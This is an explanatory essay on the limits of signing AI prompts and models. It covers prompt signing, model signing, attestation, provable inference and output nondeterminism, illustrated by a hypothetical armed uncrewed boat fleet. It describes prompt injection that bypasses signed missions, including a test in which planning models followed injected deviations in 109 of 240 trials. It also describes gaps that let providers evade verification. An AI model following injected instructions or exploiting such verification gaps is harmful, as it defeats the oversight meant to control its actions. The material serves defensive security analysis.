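# Why a signature on an AI model's prompt or configuration does not fix the behavior it causes

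## What a digital signature proves, and how a signed prompt becomes an action

A digital signature is a value computed from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. Software publishers sign their programs so that an operating system can warn about or refuse an altered copy. Security companies and researchers now apply the method to AI systems, particularly to prompts, the written instructions that a language model receives. Many of these models run as agents, which means that a surrounding program lets the model's output trigger actions such as a database query, a payment or a change in a vehicle's course.

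A signature on a prompt shows that the holder of a key approved that exact text. The action that follows also depends on the model that processes the text, the settings it runs under, chance, and the rest of the system's input at the time. The difference between approving the text and determining the action matters most in military command, where a signature may authorize the use of force.

### Keys, hashes and forgery

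Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed digital signatures in 1976. *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest, 1988) set out the security definitions that current standards still build on. A signature scheme consists of three algorithms. Key generation uses random numbers to produce a private key, which the owner keeps secret, and a matching public key, which the owner can publish. The signing algorithm takes the private key and a message and returns a signature. The verification algorithm takes the public key, the message and the signature, and returns "valid" or "invalid".

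*Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) lists the signature algorithms that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approves for federal agencies. In most of them, the signer first runs the file through a hash function, which turns input of any length into a short string of fixed length called the message digest, and then signs the digest. The digest can stand for the file because nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same digest, a property called collision resistance. If someone changes a comma in a forty-page file, the digest no longer matches and verification fails.

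Security rests on a claim about forgers. Goldwasser and colleagues assumed a strong one, who can ask the real signer to sign any messages at all and can choose each request after seeing the earlier signatures. They compared the signer with a notary public, who must sign more or less arbitrary documents on demand. The forger wins by producing a valid signature on even one message that the signer never signed, nonsense included. A scheme is unforgeable under chosen-message attack if, for every efficient forger,

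Pr[ Verify(pk, m′, σ′) = valid and m′ ∉ Q ] ≤ negl(κ)

Here pk is the public key, Q is the set of messages that the signer signed at the forger's request, and m′ and σ′ are the forger's message and signature. The number κ sets the strength of the keys, and negl(κ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in κ. The chance of a successful forgery is therefore too small to matter. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* specifies a scheme that is meant to withstand quantum computers and is designed to meet a slightly stronger requirement. A forger should also be unable to produce a second valid signature on a message that the signer has already signed.

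Forgery has a narrow meaning in these definitions. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an adversary who gets the real signer to sign a message has not forged a signature. A signature scheme can therefore be entirely secure even when officials sign files that someone else wrote to mislead them.

A signature also does not prove who owns the key that made it. Anyone can generate a key pair and claim to be the President of the United States, in NIST's example, so a verifier needs separate proof of ownership. This is usually a certificate, in which a trusted authority signs a statement that ties the public key to a name. Even then, the signature identifies the signer only if the owner has kept the private key secret, since a thief's signatures verify just as well.

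Several people can share one key by using a threshold signature, which can be produced only when a set number of key holders take part, for example three of five. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies one such scheme. It divides the private key by Shamir secret sharing, in which the key is the constant term of a polynomial and each holder's share is one point on the curve. For three of five, the polynomial has degree two, so any three points determine it, and two points reveal nothing about the key. The holders can sign without reassembling the key. In two rounds of messages, each participating holder produces a share of the signature, and a coordinator combines the shares. The result verifies against a single public key, as one person's signature would. It shows that at least three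 shares went into it, provided no adversary controls three, but not whose shares they were.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature is evidence that a key holder, or enough key holders acting together, approved the file and that nobody has changed a byte of it since. The signer cannot easily deny this later, and a third party such as a court can check it. NIST calls this non-repudiation.

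Verification uses only the public key, the file and the signature, so a file with the wrong coordinates verifies as readily as one with the right ones. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026), a design for signing robots' missions, states that a signature does not prove a mission safe or correctly written, and does not prevent misuse when the signed policy is too broad. It claims negligible probabilities only for cryptographic events such as forgeries and hash collisions. A robot with an unforgeable mission can still fail because its software selected the wrong object or confused two rooms, and how often that happens has to be measured.

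A signature does not expire by itself. NIST (2009) warned that even a signing time included in the message gives no assurance unless the verifier can trust the source of that time. Keyfactor's *What is Prompt Signing?*, a page by a company that sells signing software, gives the example of a signed instruction to transfer $1,728 to an account. An attacker who captures the instruction and resubmits it a week later causes a second payment because the signature is still valid. The usual remedy is a timestamp from a trusted authority and a freshness window, after which the verifier refuses the file. Keyfactor suggests seconds to minutes for live sessions and up to hours for batch work. The window limits the age of an order, but the verifier will still accept a recent order when the reason for it no longer holds.

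The signature also doesn't show what the signer understood. It verifies the same way whether an official studied the file for a day or approved it without reading it.

### Prompt signing as a practice

Vendors now sell prompt signing. In Keyfactor's version, the author submits a prompt to a central signing service, which checks that the author may issue that type of instruction, signs the prompt with a key that stays inside protected hardware, and adds a timestamp. The prompt, signature and certificates then travel together. Before the prompt reaches the model, software around the agent checks the signature, certificates and timestamp, and blocks the prompt if any check fails. High-risk instructions can require more than one signature, such as the author's and a security approver's. Encryption Consulting, another vendor, describes nearly the same steps and notes that no dedicated standard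 for prompt signing existed as of mid-2026. Products reuse the certificates and signature formats of ordinary code signing.

The practice suits texts that are written once and used many times, such as system prompts (standing instructions that a language model reads before anything else), task descriptions and lists of permitted tools. Keyfactor leaves out users' chat messages, retrieved documents, tool results and the model's intermediate reasoning. In a long task, these unsigned texts can easily be longer than the signed one.

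The two vendors agree that signing establishes who issued an instruction and that nobody altered it, and both add that it does not establish safety. Security Point Break's *You Wouldn't Run Unsigned Code* (2026), an article by Keyfactor executive Ellen Boehm Alkiewicz, makes the stronger claim that signing prompts gives "deterministic protection against prompt injection". Prompt injection is text from an outside source that a model treats as an instruction or that otherwise diverts it from its task. The claim holds for a forged or altered instruction that arrives through the channel where the software checks signatures, but not for an instruction hidden in a web page or an email, which nobody signed and which the agent reads after the check. Encryption Consulting's own list of threats marks signing as no help against injection through user input or retrieved documents.

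Chepuri and Srivastava tested attacks on two small language models that planned robot missions, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B. In 109 of 240 attack trials, the models followed an injected departure from the authorized mission. Such an attack does not change the signed mission, so checking the mission's signature cannot detect it.

Two of Keyfactor's other statements are also overstated. The company writes that prompt signing "only cares about the intention of the directive", yet the same page warns that verification is byte-exact and that every tool handling a prompt must preserve its character encoding and line endings. Converting a signed prompt's line endings therefore makes it fail the check even though its meaning is unchanged, while a signed prompt that misstates its author's intention still passes. Keyfactor also presents signed records as a way to demonstrate that every action of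 an agent originated from an authorized instruction. The records show which instruction the software loaded before the action, but not whether the action followed from that instruction or from something else in the model's input.

### From a signed file to an action

In a hypothetical example, a navy operates twenty uncrewed boats, each with an onboard language model that plans its actions. Five officials hold shares of a signing key, and three of them sign a mission file that sets the boats' task, limits and operating area. The boats' orders in the file are to keep vessels out of a zone, to warn a vessel before doing anything else, and to use force only against vessels showing hostile intent.

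Each boat's software first verifies the mission file. It recomputes the file's digest, checks the signature against the officials' public key and compares the timestamp with its clock. If everything matches, it passes the mission text to the model. No later step uses the signature unless the designers add further checks.

The software next combines the mission file with the rest of the context, which is all the text and data the model uses to produce an output. On a boat, this includes radar tracks, descriptions of camera images, radio messages, reports from the other boats and a record of the past hour. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025), a proposed security framework for agents, identifies the root cause of prompt injection as the lack of a clear boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted inputs in this combined text.

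A program called a tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. The officials' sentences and a stranger's radio message become parts of one sequence of numbers. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, observe that language models process instructions and data by the same mechanism. Developers can put markers around the system prompt and train a model to give it priority, but this priority is a learned tendency that may be strong and is not guaranteed to hold.

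The computer uses the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, to calculate a score for every token that could come next in this sequence. A sampling rule converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token, in many systems by a random draw. The software appends that token to the sequence and repeats the calculation until the output is complete. For a boat, the output might be a few paragraphs of reasoning followed by a line proposing to warn the vessel to the north.

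A second program has to translate the proposed action from text into a tool call, a command in a fixed format that other software can carry out. Here, the command might contain a vessel number, a radio channel and a recorded message. In the typical robot that Chepuri and Srivastava describe, this action translator sits between the planner and a low-level controller, and they list ways each part can fail. The translator may turn a vague plan into a command with more power than the task requires. The controller may execute a valid command when the machine is in an unsafe state.

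Finally, the controller operates the radio, the rudder or the weapon. The sensors record whether and how the other vessel responds, and new reports enter the context for the next round. The same signed file may be used in thousands of such rounds on twenty boats.

The whole path fits in one line:

a ~ P(a | W, R, p, c)

The action a is a draw from a probability distribution P, and the distribution depends on the four quantities after the bar:

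- W, the weights of the model;
- R, the runtime settings, which are everything besides weights and text that affects output, including the number format, the sampling rule, the software, the hardware and the available tools;
- p, the signed prompt, here the mission file;
- c, the rest of the context.

A signature on p, together with a verifier that rejects altered copies, keeps p constant. W, R and c can still change, although organizations can sign model files as well. Even when all four are fixed, the formula gives a set of probabilities, unless the settings make one action certain. The boats' behavior consists of these probabilities across every situation they may meet, and the mission file does not contain them. For example, c has one value when a fishing boat keeps its course after a warning, and another when the same boat also sends a radio message about engine trouble. The probability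 of force can differ between these two cases even though p is identical.

A signed command to a conventional machine, by contrast, determines the action. Suppose an official signs the instruction "rudder ten degrees to starboard" in the format of a ship's steering controller. The bytes hold an operation code and a number, and the controller's specification gives them exactly one meaning, so the action is a function of the signed input (a = f(p)). Keyfactor draws the same contrast between compiled programs, which return the same outputs for the same inputs, and prompts, whose results may vary with the context, the model version, random sampling and even the tone of the input. The company adds that this difference leaves the security properties of signing intact, which is correct for origin and integrity. But an approver, a person whose key helps to sign an input, can infer less about the resulting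 action from the text of a prompt alone than from a machine command.

Even the rudder command does not determine how the boat moves. Ten degrees of rudder turns a fast boat sharply and a drifting one hardly at all, and a jammed rudder does not move. Chepuri and Srivastava model this with a transition function δ(s, a), where s is the current state of the robot and its surroundings and a is an action. The function returns either the next state or a symbol meaning that the robot cannot perform the action in that state. To predict the result, the official with the rudder command has to estimate only s, but the three officials who signed the mission file have to estimate a as well.

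## What a signature on a model covers: weights, companion files and settings

The officials who sign the boats' mission file could also sign the model that processes it. This would keep both the prompt p and the weights W constant in the formula a ~ P(a | W, R, p, c). Software companies already sign models, mainly so that users can detect whether someone altered or replaced a copy on its way from the developer. A model signature usually covers several files besides the weights, but it doesn't cover many of the runtime settings R.

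### How model signing works

Developers distribute a large model as a folder of files. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, an article on the company's model catalog, shows a 131-gigabyte copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. Besides the weights, such a folder usually holds a configuration file that describes the network's structure, and tokenizer files that list the tokens and their numbers.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a software industry group, published a common format for signing these folders in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe its parts. The signing program computes a digest of every file, writes the digests into a list called a manifest, and signs the manifest. For files f₁ to fₙ and a secret key sk, the manifest m and the signature σ are

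m = ((path₁, H(f₁)), …, (pathₙ, H(fₙ)))

σ = Sign(sk, m)

Here H is the hash function, and each path gives a file's name and place in the folder. The manifest includes every file's digest, so one signature covers the whole bundle. The signature is stored apart from the model, so signing does not alter the model's files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that a single envelope holds the manifest and the signature, so users don't have to handle two extra files.

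According to its documentation, the project's software, *model-signing 1.1.1*, verifies a model by first checking the signature on the manifest. It then computes the digests of the files on the user's disk and compares them with the signed ones. The signer can use a plain key, a certificate from an organization's own authority, or Sigstore, a service that ties the signature to an online identity and records it in a public log.

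Google, which helped build the software, advises users to verify a model each time someone uploads it to a public collection, a developer puts it into an application, or another team trains it further. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its catalog. Google's assurance holds only if the developer's training systems are free of intruders, since a signature made after tampering covers the altered model. Further training also produces new weights, which need a new signature.

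On a boat, the software would check the signature before loading the model and refuse to start if the check failed. A successful check shows that the files on the disk matched the approved ones at that moment. The software then has to load those files and run the model with particular settings.

### What can stay outside the bundle

The OpenSSF format can cover any file that the publisher puts in the folder, including training datasets. It doesn't cover choices that an operator makes when starting the model or sending it a request. There can be many such choices. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposal for proving which model an online service ran, lists fourteen items in its full description of a model, including the weights. A few items serve only the proof, but most affect the output, such as the number format, the templates, the hidden prompts, the sampling rule and the rule for when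 to stop.

Number precision is one of the easiest settings to change. Developers often publish weights as 16-bit numbers, and an operator can save memory by having the software round them to 8 or 4 bits while loading, which is called quantization. In *DiFR*, a study of ways to check what a provider ran, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) quantized two of their three models to 4 bits with a single start-up option in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. The signed files don't change, so they still verify, even though the computer now calculates with different numbers.

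In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) converted the language model Qwen2.5-32B from 16-bit arithmetic to integer-only arithmetic. The two versions ranked the same token first at 86.3% of positions in a test text. Two newer models, converted in a similar way, scored within 1.7 points of their originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. An approver who compared only test scores could conclude that nothing important had changed, even if the converted model ranked a different token first at about one position in seven. One different token can also change the rest of the text.

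The chat template turns a conversation into a single text and adds the markers that separate the system prompt from other messages. Developers usually ship a template with the tokenizer, but the operator's software can apply another one. If that other template's markers differ from those used in training, the model may give the mission file less priority than the developer intended, or treat it as an ordinary message.

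Sampling settings act after the model has calculated its scores. The most familiar one, temperature, is a number T that controls how often the software picks a lower-scoring token. If token i has the score ℓᵢ, its probability is

P(i) = exp(ℓᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ / T)

Suppose a boat's model gives "warn" a score of 4 and "ram" a score of 1, and no other token has a realistic chance. The probability of "ram" is 4.7% at a temperature of 1, 18% at 2 and 0.25% at 0.5. If the operator sets the software to always take the highest-scoring token, the probability is zero. The weights and the mission file are identical in all four cases. *LLM-42* (2026), a paper on making outputs repeatable, notes that different sampling settings can produce different outputs and that this is intentional. A file in the bundle may recommend settings, but the operator can usually override them with each request.

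The software that runs a model also affects its output. Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B in vLLM and in a second program from Hugging Face, with the same weights and a copy of the same sampling procedure. For this model, the largest differences between the two programs were about as big as those from storing part of the model's working memory at 8-bit precision. Software faults can have larger effects. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 incident at Anthropic in which a bug kept the company's service from picking the most likely tokens. The service sometimes answered English prompts with Thai or Chinese characters, and the bug went undetected for weeks. Checking the signed weights would not have found the bug, because it was in the serving software.

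They also cite tests of companies that offered the model Kimi K2. Some of these companies' versions were only 61–72% similar to a reference version, based on rough statistics about how the model called tools. The figures don't show which setting or fault caused the differences.

Tool definitions are usually part of the text the model processes. They name each available tool and describe its purpose and the format of its commands. If the boats' definitions list only a radio and a horn, the model has no valid way to request a water cannon. Adding the cannon to the list lets the model request it, without changing the weights or the mission file. An engineer can also change the program behind a tool, so that the same "warn vessel" command sounds a horn one week and fires a flare the next.

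The last addition is the provider's prompt. A contractor that runs the model for the navy might put its own instructions before the mission file, perhaps to shorten answers and save money. Song lists this among the substitutions customers cannot see, along with a smaller model, a lower limit on reasoning, a cached answer to a similar request, and a shortened context that drops earlier messages. Customers cannot detect occasional substitutions from the visible text alone.

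An organization can close much of this gap by writing the settings into a file, adding that file to the signed bundle, and using a launcher that rejects any other values. The launcher and the serving software then need signatures too. The system will still receive new inputs after signing.

### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

Conventional software has the same problem. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than one percent of all Windows machines.

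CrowdStrike's product includes a kernel driver, a program that runs with the operating system's privileges, so a fault in it can stop the whole computer. The driver was signed, and each release had passed Microsoft's certification tests. Between releases, the company sent out content files with patterns of suspicious activity for the driver to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes this content as "configuration data" and stresses that it is not code. The tests used the content files current at the time, so they could not include a file written later.

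In February 2024, the company had added a new type of pattern with 21 fields, but the driver supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch caused no trouble for months because every pattern of this type had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the driver never had to look up the missing value. All twelve automated test cases also used a wildcard there, so testing did not reveal the mismatch. On July 19, a new content file required a specific value in field 21. A separate checking program approved the file because it was written for a driver that supplied 21 values. The driver then read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

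The content file was authentic. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024) later explained that the driver's software accepts these files only over a connection tied to the company's own certificate, checks each one against its expected digest, and checks it again before loading it from disk. A digital signature on the file would also have verified, and the machines would still have crashed.

The driver corresponds to a signed model with its software, and the content file to a new prompt or mission file. CrowdStrike describes the part that failed as a fixed sequence of text comparisons, which cannot do general arithmetic or change its own instructions. Even this limited program had an input its makers had never tried. A language model accepts any text and uses a much larger calculation to produce its output.

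The comparison is less close for repair, because when a model takes a bad action, there is often no single faulty line to correct. CrowdStrike's engineers found the mismatch by examining a crashed computer's memory, and had a correction for the build tools the same day. They later made the driver check the number of values before reading them, and began sending new content to small groups of machines first. Gradual release would also help with AI systems.

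### Why a complete bundle does not reveal the behavior

An engineer who reads the source code of the CrowdStrike driver can see that it supplies 20 values, but nobody can read a model's weights this way. Researchers can study some of what happens inside a network, so Google's description of models as "an uninspectable collection of weights" is a little strong, but the weights contain no list of rules that an approver could read. If a boat's model tends to warn vessels before using force, that tendency comes from the combined effect of a great many numbers on a particular input. The digest in the manifest identifies those numbers exactly, but an approver can't learn from it whether the model has that tendency.

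Approvers therefore have to rely on tests, and some simple arithmetic shows how far these go. Suppose that a model takes an unacceptable action with probability q in each situation, and that testers try n independent situations drawn from the same range as real missions. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest q that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect test record:

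q ≈ 3 / n

A model that passes 3,000 tests in a row could still fail about once in every thousand decisions. At that rate, twenty boats making 1,000 decisions each would take about twenty unacceptable actions, and the model's signature would verify before and after each one.

This calculation favors the testers because it assumes that the tests resemble the mission. The CrowdStrike tests did not, since they used a wildcard in the last field, and more tests of that kind would never have found the fault. Weights can also encode behavior that tests miss, whether it arose by accident or someone put it there deliberately.

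### Attestation

A file signature cannot show that a boat was running the model and settings its approvers signed when it acted, because someone could verify one set of files and run another. Attestation provides signed evidence of what was running.

Hardware attestation uses a processor with a built-in secret key. Many designs also have an enclave, a protected area that keeps a program and its data separate from the rest of the machine, including from the machine's operator. The details vary, but the procedure generally works as follows:

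1. During start-up, the hardware computes a digest of the software before running it and stores this measurement where later programs cannot overwrite it.
2. The measured software computes digests of the weights and settings as it loads them, and adds these to the record.
3. A verifier sends a random number that it has never used before.
4. The hardware signs the measurements together with this number. The result is called a quote.
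5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, confirms the random number, and compares the measurements with the approved values.

The random number stops anyone from replaying an old quote. The evidence covers only what the software measures. If it measures the weights but not the temperature setting, an operator can change the temperature and still obtain a valid quote.

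*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) is an individual draft for internet standards that expired in October 2026. It proposes extending this evidence to individual outputs through a chain of signed records, each containing the digest of the one before. The first records cover the training data and the weights. If the developer quantizes the model, another record links the smaller version to the original and gives the rounding error for each layer. A deployment record then ties a new signing key to the digest of the weights and to a hardware quote. Finally, the system uses that key to sign each output together with the digests of the prompt and the weights, the time, and a number used only once.

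To check an output, a recipient verifies its signature, confirms that it is recent (the draft recommends a limit of 300 seconds), and can then follow the chain back. Sharif's sample deployment record has no field for the sampling settings, the chat template or a provider's added prompt. Unless the hardware quote covers them, two deployments could differ in all three and still have equally valid records.

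Attestation also moves trust to other parties. Song points out that a signed receipt comes from the same party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. Hardware quotes reduce this problem, but they work only on certain processors. They also require the customer to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to attacks that extract secrets from signals such as timing or power use. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a survey of the field, describes enclaves as fast and names dependence on the manufacturer as their main drawback.

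### Proving which model produced an output

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the hardware. Solberg states the claim to be proved as

y = F(W, x, r)

Here x is the input, r is the random seed for sampling, y is the output, and F is the entire calculation. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that prevents it from switching to other weights later. After producing an answer, it translates the calculation into a very large set of equations and proves that it knows intermediate values that satisfy them all. For matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the calculation, many systems use a method called sumcheck, which checks a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds. In each round, the provider must answer a random challenge, and a false claim is overwhelmingly likely to fail at least one of them. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps chosen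 values secret, such as the weights.

Until recently, these proofs were too slow for practical use. Xia and colleagues review an early system for language models that took more than 13 minutes to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a response came from it. According to Solberg, FlashProve can prove outputs of Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters, without revealing the weights. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the overhead as 70 to 95 times.

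Under FlashProve's default policy, a proof checks only the single highest-scoring next token after a stretch of text and does not check sampling. Solberg's own system, Sable, checks every token of a reply, including the sampling and the decision to stop. But its proofs are much larger and could gradually leak the weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public.

Both systems prove an integer version of the model because their equations require exact arithmetic. A navy that wanted such proofs would have to test the integer version and put it on its boats, since the proofs would not apply to the 16-bit original. For Song, this mismatch is a more basic problem than the cost.

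FlashProve-Next therefore leaves the provider's normal software in place and checks random samples of its work, allowing for rounding. If a fraction σ of the computation is wrong, k samples catch at least one bad part with probability 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ. The standard version takes 105 samples from each of three groups. If half of a group is wrong, all 105 samples miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, and even a provider that makes 2⁶⁴ attempts has only about one chance in two trillion of escaping detection in that group. But with the default thresholds, a provider can skip or replace just under half of the work, or just under half of the tokens, and still pass every time. This may be acceptable to a customer checking whether a company is secretly using a cheaper model, but it is far too loose for an inquiry into one decision to use force, where a single token may matter. Lowering the threshold to one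 tenth raises the number of samples to 2,073 and the proving work by a factor of 6.6.

Statistical checks are much cheaper, but the verifier needs its own copy of the weights. In the main method that Karvonen and colleagues propose, Token-DiFR, the provider and the verifier use the same random seed. The verifier runs the provider's text through a trusted copy of the model and works out which token it would have picked at each position. Honest runs also differ slightly because of rounding, so the method does not demand an exact match. It measures how far the provider's token fell short of the verifier's choice:

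δ = (ℓ_v + T·g_v) − (ℓ_p + T·g_p)

The subscripts v and p stand for the verifier's and the provider's token, ℓ is a token's score, T is the temperature, and g is random noise from the shared seed. δ is zero if the tokens match, which happened at over 98% of positions in honest runs. A mismatch caused by rounding usually produces a small δ, since the two tokens were nearly tied. The verifier averages δ over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a limit set from honest runs.

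The researchers reported accuracy as AUC, which is 1 when a test separates honest from altered runs perfectly and 0.5 when it does no better than chance. They calculated it for tests that wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens, but typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens for subtler changes, such as 8-bit storage of the working memory. With Qwen3-30B-A3B on mixed hardware, the standard score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0. A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed values from inside the network and needs far fewer tokens, but it cannot check the sampling.

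| Method | Models tested | Reported cost | Error rates and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve, as Solberg and Pogorelec describe it | Llama 4 Maverick | 70–95 times overhead; about 19 MB per request | Checks one token by default; does not check sampling |
| Sable (Solberg) | Qwen2.5-32B | 41–50 times the normal running time; 92.5 seconds, 6.4 cents and 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | Soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³, before allowing for repeated attempts |
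| FlashProve-Next (Song) | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 seconds on one GPU; 8 MiB | At most a 2⁻²⁰ chance of accepting violations above the thresholds in the timed version; no false alarms in 3.8 million calibration checks on five models |
| Token-DiFR (Karvonen and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models | No extra work for the provider; one pass through the model for the verifier | AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit quantization within 300 tokens |
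| Activation-DiFR (Karvonen and colleagues) | The same three models | Often less than one byte of extra data per token | AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit quantization with two tokens |

The overhead figures for FlashProve and Sable have different baselines, so they do not show which system is faster. Either would probably be too slow to check a boat's decision before the boat acts. The navy could store the inputs and outputs and generate proofs for the important ones afterward. After a wrongful use of force, a valid proof could rule out a replaced model as the cause. Token-DiFR would be less useful here, since it tests a whole batch of text and a decision to fire may take only a few dozen tokens.

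A valid proof also does not show that the inputs were accurate. Song explicitly excludes the accuracy of information from outside tools, so a boat with a faulty radar could produce a valid proof for an attack on the wrong vessel. Each proof covers the value of F for one input x that has already occurred, but before a mission the approvers need to know what F will return for radar tracks and radio messages that do not exist yet. Proofs from earlier patrols can confirm which model produced the recorded actions, but the approvers still have to generalize from those records and from tests to predict the next action.

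## Why the same signed input can produce different actions on different runs

A boat could meet the same situation twice, with the same signed files and settings, and warn the other vessel the first time but block its path the second. In the formula a ~ P(a | W, R, p, c), everything after the bar is the same both times, but the software draws the action a at random. An operator can switch off the random draw, but most servers will still produce slightly different numbers from run to run, and occasionally a different action, because their rounding errors depend on how many other requests they are handling.

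### Sampling

Suppose that a boat's model has four possible actions, and that a single token decides between them. The temperature formula turns the model's scores into these probabilities:

| Action | Score | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.2 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 4 | 64.4% | 86.5% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Follow | 3 | 23.7% | 11.7% | 0.67% | 0% |
| Block | 2 | 8.7% | 1.6% | 0.0045% | 0% |
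| Ram | 1 | 3.2% | 0.21% | 0.00003% | 0% |

"Temperature 0" usually means always taking the highest-scoring token, also called greedy decoding. If all twenty boats meet this situation once, the chance that at least one rams is 48% at temperature 1 and 4.2% at temperature 0.5.

In practice, an action rarely depends on one draw. The model usually produces some reasoning first, and each token in it affects all the later ones. If z stands for a possible reasoning text, the probability of an action is a sum over all such texts:

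P(a | W, R, p, c) = Σ_z P(z | W, R, p, c) · P(a | z, W, R, p, c)

One run might describe a vessel as "drifting" and another as "approaching". Each description could make the final action almost certain, yet the two runs would end in different actions.

A program calculates the random numbers from a starting value called the seed. An operator who fixes the seed gets the same draws each time, so output can be repeatable without temperature 0. Some services offer little control over the seed or the temperature. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, reports that some reasoning models do not accept temperature 0. According to OpenRouter, which provides access to many companies' models, the temperature setting has no effect on Claude Opus 4.7.

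Temperature 0 can also make a model worse at its task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software problems, with several models and settings. One model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of the problems at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Temperature made no significant difference for another model, Devstral-2.

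### Why output varies at temperature zero

Computers usually store a model's numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

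A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token. To save time, a server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and its software divides the sums among the processor's cores in whatever way is fastest for that batch size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four numbers. For a single request, the software splits the list between two cores and computes (a + b) + (c + d). For four requests, each core adds up whole lists, so the same sum becomes ((a + b) + c) + d. The two results can differ in their last digits.

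A server that receives exactly the same set of requests will repeat its output, but a user controls only one of those requests, and the others change from moment to moment. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) argues that the variation in ordinary language models does not come from parallel cores finishing in an unpredictable order, as many engineers had thought. He repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result each time.

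The tiny differences matter only when two tokens have nearly equal scores. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a change in the last bit can then reverse their order, and the text continues from a different token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect on token probabilities and found it smallest for probabilities near 0 or 1. The effect was about the same for four Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters, so a larger model would not obviously help.

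A boat whose onboard computer handles one request at a time would avoid this cause. But if the navy ran the model on a server ashore, a boat's action could depend on how many other boats sent requests at the same moment. The hardware matters too. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, used greedy decoding with different types and numbers of graphics processors and different batch sizes, and found that the length of a response could differ by as much as 9,000 tokens.

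### Differences in wording and differences in action

In his main test, Horace He sent Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and eight gave it as "New York City". When Horace He replaced the calculations with versions that always add in the same order, whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

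The first difference was in wording, since Queens is part of New York City. He does not report whether later differences changed the meaning. Differences in a physicist's biography are also unlikely to have much consequence, so the test is better evidence of how often texts diverge than of how much the divergence matters.

Tests with agents show that outcomes can also change. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B on the same software problems ten times at temperature 0, and it solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of them. The runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. Some of this variation may have come from the agents' tools rather than rounding. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web programming, compared two runs of the same model at temperature 0 and found that 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) succeeded in one run and failed in the other.

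Average scores can hide such changes. *MemCode* (2026) repeated a memory test of 1,540 questions six times at temperature 0, and the totals differed by at most 13 correct answers. Totals this stable are reassuring for anyone comparing models, but two runs with the same total can fail on different questions. An official who authorizes force needs to know about the individual decisions.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured wording and actions separately. Six models each carried out 19 office tasks, such as finding emails and scheduling meetings, ten times at temperature 1. On a scale where 1 means identical across runs, the sequence of tools scored 0.87 and the details passed to them, such as names and dates, scored 0.69. The final messages matched exactly less than 5% of the time. Differences in the details had no clear link to failure, because many were harmless, such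 as "Alice" versus "alice". On a boat, however, the details would include the number identifying the vessel to warn or attack, so a difference could change the target.

### The cost of repeatable output

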